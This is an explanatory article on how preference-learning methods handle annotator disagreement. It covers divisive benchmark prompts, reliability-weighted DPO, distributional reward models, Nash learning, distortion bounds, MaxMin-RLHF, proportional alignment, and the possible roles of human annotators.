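On some benchmark items, people prefer different responses, so there is no wrong label to correct. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues argue that general tests of ability should leave such items out. They found that a model judge named a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators preferred different responses and 73% of those where they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the rates were 57% and 65%.

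The judge also favored particular policies. When annotators were divided over whether a model should comply with a request, the judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When a prompt was ambiguous, the judge gave answers that covered several meanings an average of 8.5 out of 10, and requests for clarification an average of 6.9. Training a model to refuse or ask for clarification in such cases would therefore lower its score.

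To find prompts that divide annotators without recruiting more people, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how likely an annotator was to give a response each score from 1 to 5. They multiplied the predicted chances of a 1 and a 5, so a response counts as divisive if both are likely. They applied this to WildBench, which uses a model judge to score answers to real users' prompts. For each prompt, they averaged this product over responses from five leading models.

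The researchers then examined the 50 most divisive prompts, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. A model asked for clarification on six of these, and that response lost on five of the six.

Removing all 50 would also remove at least 21 prompts with neither problem. On HelpSteer2, the detector rated a diverging pair as more divisive than an agreed one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it must also miss many divided prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors examine the flagged prompts before removing them, but they don't report how removal would affect model rankings.

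A stricter filter would remove much more. Dropping every diverging pair would remove 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. In the designers' data, dropping every 3–2 split would raise the average majority share from 74% to 86% but remove 47% of the pairs. Designers in general may have a clear favorite in some of those pairs, which the panel of five missed by chance.

Removing the divided pairs also changes what the benchmark measures. Without requests that divide people, it can't test whether a model refuses too often or guesses when it should ask for clarification. Zhu and colleagues instead recommend keeping these pairs and reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 votes. Readers can then see how well a system does where people agree, even if it scores low on the 3–2 pairs.

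## What can be used in place of a single ordering?

Developers who suspect that their labels fit no single ordering can weight annotators by reliability, predict a range of scores for each response, or train a model that varies its answers. Each remedy suits a particular cause of disagreement, and some do harm when the cause is different.

### Estimating who is reliable

If one ordering exists and some annotators are careless, a developer can estimate each annotator's error rate and give the careful ones more weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to do this without knowing the right answers. Their procedure estimates the correct labels, calculates how often each annotator matches them, uses those rates to improve the estimates, and repeats. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, extended the idea to pairwise comparisons.

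Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply it to language models. Their method can modify several ways of training on preference labels, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. RE-PO assumes that every pair has one true preference and that each annotator's labels match it at a fixed rate, r, the annotator's reliability. If the model in training gives the annotator's choice a probability p of being the better response, the chance that the label is correct is

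w = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

If an annotator's reliability is 90%, a label that the model gives a 70% chance has a 95% probability of being correct, and one that it gives a 30% chance has a 79% probability. Training then uses this probability, w, to split the label into w of a vote for the annotator's choice and 1 − w of a vote for the other response. The annotator's new reliability is the average of w over all their labels.

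Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with two language models and four training methods. It raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval in all eight combinations, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. But the datasets didn't record who gave each label, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. RE-PO could then discount only labels to which the model assigned a low probability. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, also depended on starting the reliability estimate at 90%. With three other starting values, the win rate was about 31%.

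MultiPref does identify its annotators, and its training data includes 227. Training on this data with RE-PO raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a Llama model from 36.7% to 41.1% and that of a Mistral model from 28.8% to 31.8%. RE-PO assigned high reliability to most annotators and gave a minority much less weight. That minority may have been careless, or may have had different preferences from the majority. The higher win rates don't show which, because AlpacaEval's model judge may favor the same responses as the majority.

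Differences in taste matter here because RE-PO treats all disagreement as error. Suppose every pair in a dataset contains a detailed answer and a short one. Seven of ten annotators always choose the detailed answer, three always choose the short one, and nobody makes a mistake. A model fitted to these labels gives the detailed answer a 70% chance of being preferred. If everyone starts with a reliability of 90%, the formula raises the majority's reliability to 95% and lowers the minority's to 79%. Refitting to the reweighted labels makes the model favor the detailed answer more strongly, which makes the minority look less reliable still. Over the next three rounds, the minority's reliability falls to 59%, 25% and 3%. At 3%, training counts each of their labels almost entirely as a vote for the detailed answer.

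This follows from assuming there is one true label. If the detailed answer is truly better, people who never choose it must always be wrong. Cao and colleagues also checked their reliability estimates by adding errors to a dataset at known rates, and the estimates tracked those rates closely. But they treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when annotators have different values.

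Reliability models are best for questions with a right answer, such as whether a stated dose is correct. For other questions, a developer can first show the same pairs again to annotators with low reliability estimates, to distinguish carelessness from an unusual but stable taste.

### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can reveal hidden context by predicting a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed two versions of this method, which they call distributional preference learning. One gives each response a mean score, m, and a standard deviation, d, and calculates the chance that A beats B as

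P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(d(A)² + d(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 2 instead, A should win only 69% of the time. During training, a response gets a large standard deviation if it beats strong rivals and loses to weak ones more often than a single score would predict. The other version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and gives each one a probability. Neither version needs annotator identities or repeated labels.

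To estimate how much hidden context a dataset contains, the researchers calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses' means rather than from the spread around each mean. In one version of the method, this share was 0.53 for the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone. In the other version, the shares were 0.41, 0.63 and 0.53. The mixture had the lowest share in both versions, but a share of 0.53 came from the mixed labels in one and from the harmlessness labels alone in the other. The share is therefore useful for comparing datasets under the same version, but no fixed value shows whether a dataset has hidden context.

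Reinforcement learning requires one number for each response, so the developer must choose how to summarize the range of predicted scores. With the mean, the two versions scored the harmful response higher on 30.5% and 32.1% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. Using the 1st percentile instead, the level that 99% of a response's predicted scores exceed, favors responses that do well by both standards. It lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points in the first version and stayed the same in the second.

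Such a cautious score lets the users who like a response least veto it. In the college example, most users value the Pell Grant information at −1, so a response that includes it has a 1st percentile of −1, while a response without it scores 0. The chatbot would leave the information out, even though including it is better on average.

Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models on every annotator's labels and used them to find pairs that people disagree on. The distributional models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models on AUROC, used earlier to measure how well a model separates disputed pairs from agreed ones. Standard models scored slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the distributional models still mistake many disputed pairs for agreed ones. They are more useful for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators than for deciding automatically which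 labels to drop.

The formula above also treats the scores of A and B as independent, although the same person judges both. Someone who dislikes long answers will dislike both responses if both are long. And this version can't reproduce a majority cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

### Mixing answers when majorities form a cycle

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, can represent a cycle because it doesn't give each response a score. It searches for a policy (a set of probabilities for giving each response) that no other policy beats on average, and at least one such policy always exists. Voting theorists call the same rule maximal lotteries.

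In the painkiller example, A beats B by 30 percentage points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the policy answers A, B and C. Against a rival that always answers A, the policy gains 20 points when it answers C and loses 30 when it answers B, so it breaks even if 20c = 30b. Breaking even against B requires 30a = 50c, and against C it requires 50b = 20a. The only probabilities that satisfy all three equations and add up to 100% are 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C.

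B gets the lowest probability even though it has the highest Borda count. The probability of each response depends on the margin between the other two. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, so each response gets a third. Then some labellers who ranked B just below C move it just above C, so that 80% now prefer B to C. Nothing else changes, but B's probability falls to 20% and A's rises to 60%. Because B now beats C by a larger margin, the policy gives more weight to A, which beats B. Kim and colleagues list this as a failure of monotonicity, the principle that a response should never lose probability because people rank it higher.

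When there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always gives that response. In the earlier 55/45 example, Nash learning always answers A, which 45% of labellers rank last. It also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, because it uses only how often each response beats another. It would leave out the Pell Grant information, just as an ordinary reward model would.

The method also has practical drawbacks. The developer needs a model that predicts which response in each pair would be preferred, and typically trains the language model by having it compete against itself. If the solution is a mixture, a user who asks the same question twice may get opposite advice.

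### How much value can a method lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares Nash learning with RLHF and DPO by how well each serves users on average. The measure is distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average value any policy could provide to the average value the method's policy provides. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average value that was possible.

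The researchers assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A user who values two responses at u and v prefers the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u − v))), where a larger β means more consistent choices. The main results allow unlimited comparisons and consider one prompt at a time. They involve the quantity

D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

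If a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.60 and D is about 2.34.

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | D | At least D |

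The upper limit for RLHF and DPO in the middle column is about 5.5 when β is 4.60. For large β, their distortion is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the two are equivalent under these assumptions.

An example shows why no method can do better than D. Suppose 4.5% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 95.5% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.02. Nearly everyone in the small group picks A over any alternative, while the large group prefers the alternatives only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every pair of responses splits evenly. A is worth 0.045 on average and the others 0.019, a ratio of about 2.34, but single comparisons from unidentified users don't reveal which response is A. With many responses to choose from, a guess will almost always be wrong.

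RLHF can do worse when the model must stay close to its starting point, as developers usually require. Suppose 5% of users value response Y at 1 and responses X and Z at 0. The rest value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, which the starting model almost never produces. Y beats Z 5.9% of the time, because the small group prefers Y, while X beats Z only 5.1% of the time. The reward model therefore scores Y above X. The language model can't move far enough to produce Z often, so it learns to produce Y, worth 0.05 on average, instead of X, worth about 0.21. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between X and Y, which X wins about 70% of the time.

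This result depends on a mismatch between the responses that labellers compare and those that the model can produce. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is a common way to collect labels. They prove that if a developer chooses the pairs so that some responses are compared with certain others unusually often, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit, but the guarantee for Nash learning still holds.

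The guarantee weakens as people's choices become more consistent. If users pick a worthless response over a perfect one only once in 10,000 comparisons, D rises to about 4.6. Random variation in people's choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are, because they waver more between responses they value almost equally. A perfectly consistent user gives the same label for a slight preference as for a strong one.

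Distortion also measures the worst case, so a lower bound on it does not show that Nash learning serves ordinary users better in practice. The researchers acknowledge that a high average can still leave a small group with nothing.

### Serving groups with different values

The most direct way to handle differing values is to train a separate reward model for each group of users, or one that adapts to each person. In the painkiller example, every user could then get the answer that their group ranks first. Sriyash Poddar and colleagues (2024) infer hidden characteristics of each user from their labels. Daiwei Chen and colleagues (2024) represent users' preferences in a shared space, where they can place a new user from only a few labels.

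These methods need several labels from the same person. Gölz and colleagues point out that developers can't sort users into groups if each user gives only one anonymous comparison. Personalization also can't settle disputes about answers that affect other people. If one user wants instructions for making a weapon and another wants the chatbot to refuse, giving each the answer they prefer doesn't satisfy the second user.

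When one policy has to serve everyone, MaxMin-RLHF (2024) sorts labellers into groups, fits a reward model to each, and maximizes the reward of whichever group is worst off. Suppose each group in the painkiller example gives 2 points to its favorite response, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Under this objective, the best policy gives each response a third of the time, so every group averages 1 point. The result would be the same if one group made up 1% of labellers, because group size isn't part of the objective.

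This protects small groups, but it requires rewards to be comparable across groups. Adding 10 points to all of one group's scores would not change its Bradley-Terry probabilities, but that group would no longer count as the worst off. The labels don't provide a common scale, so the developer has to choose one.

Kim and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. It aims to give each response with a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise labels give only an upper limit on each share. For example, if A beats C 40% of the time, at most 40% of people can rank A first. The method uses each response's lowest win rate against any other response as its limit, and sets the probabilities in proportion to these limits.

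In the painkiller example, the lowest win rates are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. They add up to 100%, so the policy matches the group sizes exactly. Usually the lowest win rates add up to more than that. In the earlier example of two populations with identical pairwise rates, they are 60%, 40% and 40%, which add up to 140%, and the policy gives the responses about 43%, 29% and 29% of the time. This isn't proportional in either population, because nobody ranks B first in one and only 20% rank A first in the other. But the policy still gives each response at least 1/1.4, or 71%, of its true share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the labels.

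The guarantee can be much weaker with many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise labels can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its share in all populations, where M is the number of responses. With 100 responses, that is 2% of its share. Their method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with 20% of the population can't raise the probability of its favorite above 60%, whereas under RLHF or Nash learning it might raise it to 100%.

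Proportionality makes the policy's choices somewhat less popular. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, its choices beat randomly chosen films 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. But every film got at least 49% of its share, while the other methods gave some people's favorites no chance of being chosen. The researchers can adjust the method to favor popular responses more, but they prove that no method can both guarantee every group some representation and always choose the Condorcet winner.

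Their tests on a language model with 3 billion parameters are less conclusive. On questions about favorite colors, the lowest share rose from zero under DPO to 9%, but the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On more realistic prompts that divided people by expertise, the lowest share rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the responses for those prompts, which adds errors.

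The table shows what each method would do in the painkiller example if the developer placed no other limits on the language model.

| Method | A | B | C | Users who get their favorite | Users who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0% | 100% | 0% | 35% | 25% |
| Nash learning | 50% | 20% | 30% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
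| Proportional method | 40% | 35% | 25% | 34.5% | 32.8% |
| Personalized reward models, if accurate | 40% | 35% | 25% | 100% | 0% |

The proportional method and personalization give the same mix of answers overall, but only personalization matches the answers to the people who prefer them. RLHF goes against the 65% majority that prefers A to B, but of the four methods that treat everyone alike, it gives the fewest users their last choice. Someone who wants to avoid bad answers could reasonably prefer RLHF's result to a lottery.

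### Whose labels count, and as what?

The choice among these methods depends on what role annotators are meant to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designer's own judgment to cases the designer has no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can represent the public, which gives them the authority to make decisions that bind the developer.

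| Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designer | People who judge as the designer would | Usually as error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | As part of the finding, by keeping the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

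Reliability models suit the first two rows. In the other two, they would remove the people the developer recruited for their different views. Reward models that predict a range of scores suit evidence about a community. For authority, Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point, especially when people who lose one vote may win others, but accepts that the choice needs a moral argument. Nash learning, MaxMin-RLHF and proportional alignment are rival procedures for that purpose, and their mathematical guarantees can't show which is fairest.

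Real projects often mix the roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. They favored annotators who agreed with them and used a shared chat room to answer annotators' questions about difficult cases, which fits the role of extension. But they also tested whether annotators could recognize speech that was sensitive for different groups, which Coyne reads as a search for independent evidence. They asked annotators to look for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs but didn't specify whether to judge by company policy, the annotators' own views or the public's. Annotators who answer different questions can disagree even if they share values, and Coyne suggests that this partly explains low agreement in the field.

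Confusing the roles can also hide who is responsible. A developer that claims to follow the public's judgment, but selects annotators who agree with its own staff, appears to share responsibility for the results while keeping control of them. A fairer voting rule would not fix this, because the selection of annotators biases the labels before they are counted.

One objection is that paid annotators can't have authority over the company that hires them and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that organizations can delegate power to bodies that then act independently, as governments do with some agencies. That is possible in principle, but the developer would have to accept results it dislikes. A random sample of the public also costs more than a pool of available workers.

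Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and choosing the annotators' role for each one. Whether a medication dose is correct is a factual question, so annotators should provide evidence. Tone can be left to the designer, perhaps with evidence about what customers like. Whether words in a popular song are offensive depends on a community's standards. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne favors giving annotators authority. The election had a factual winner, but whether the chatbot should answer is a separate question on which people reasonably disagree.

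In the painkiller example, pharmacists could check the dose, and the designer or each user could decide how long the answer should be. Someone would still have to decide how much the risk of harm matters compared with a quick answer. Coyne accepts that separating the qualities doesn't settle this, and argues that the same choice of roles applies to this question too. A developer who trains one reward model on all the labels also sets such a weight, usually by how many labels of each kind the dataset happens to contain.
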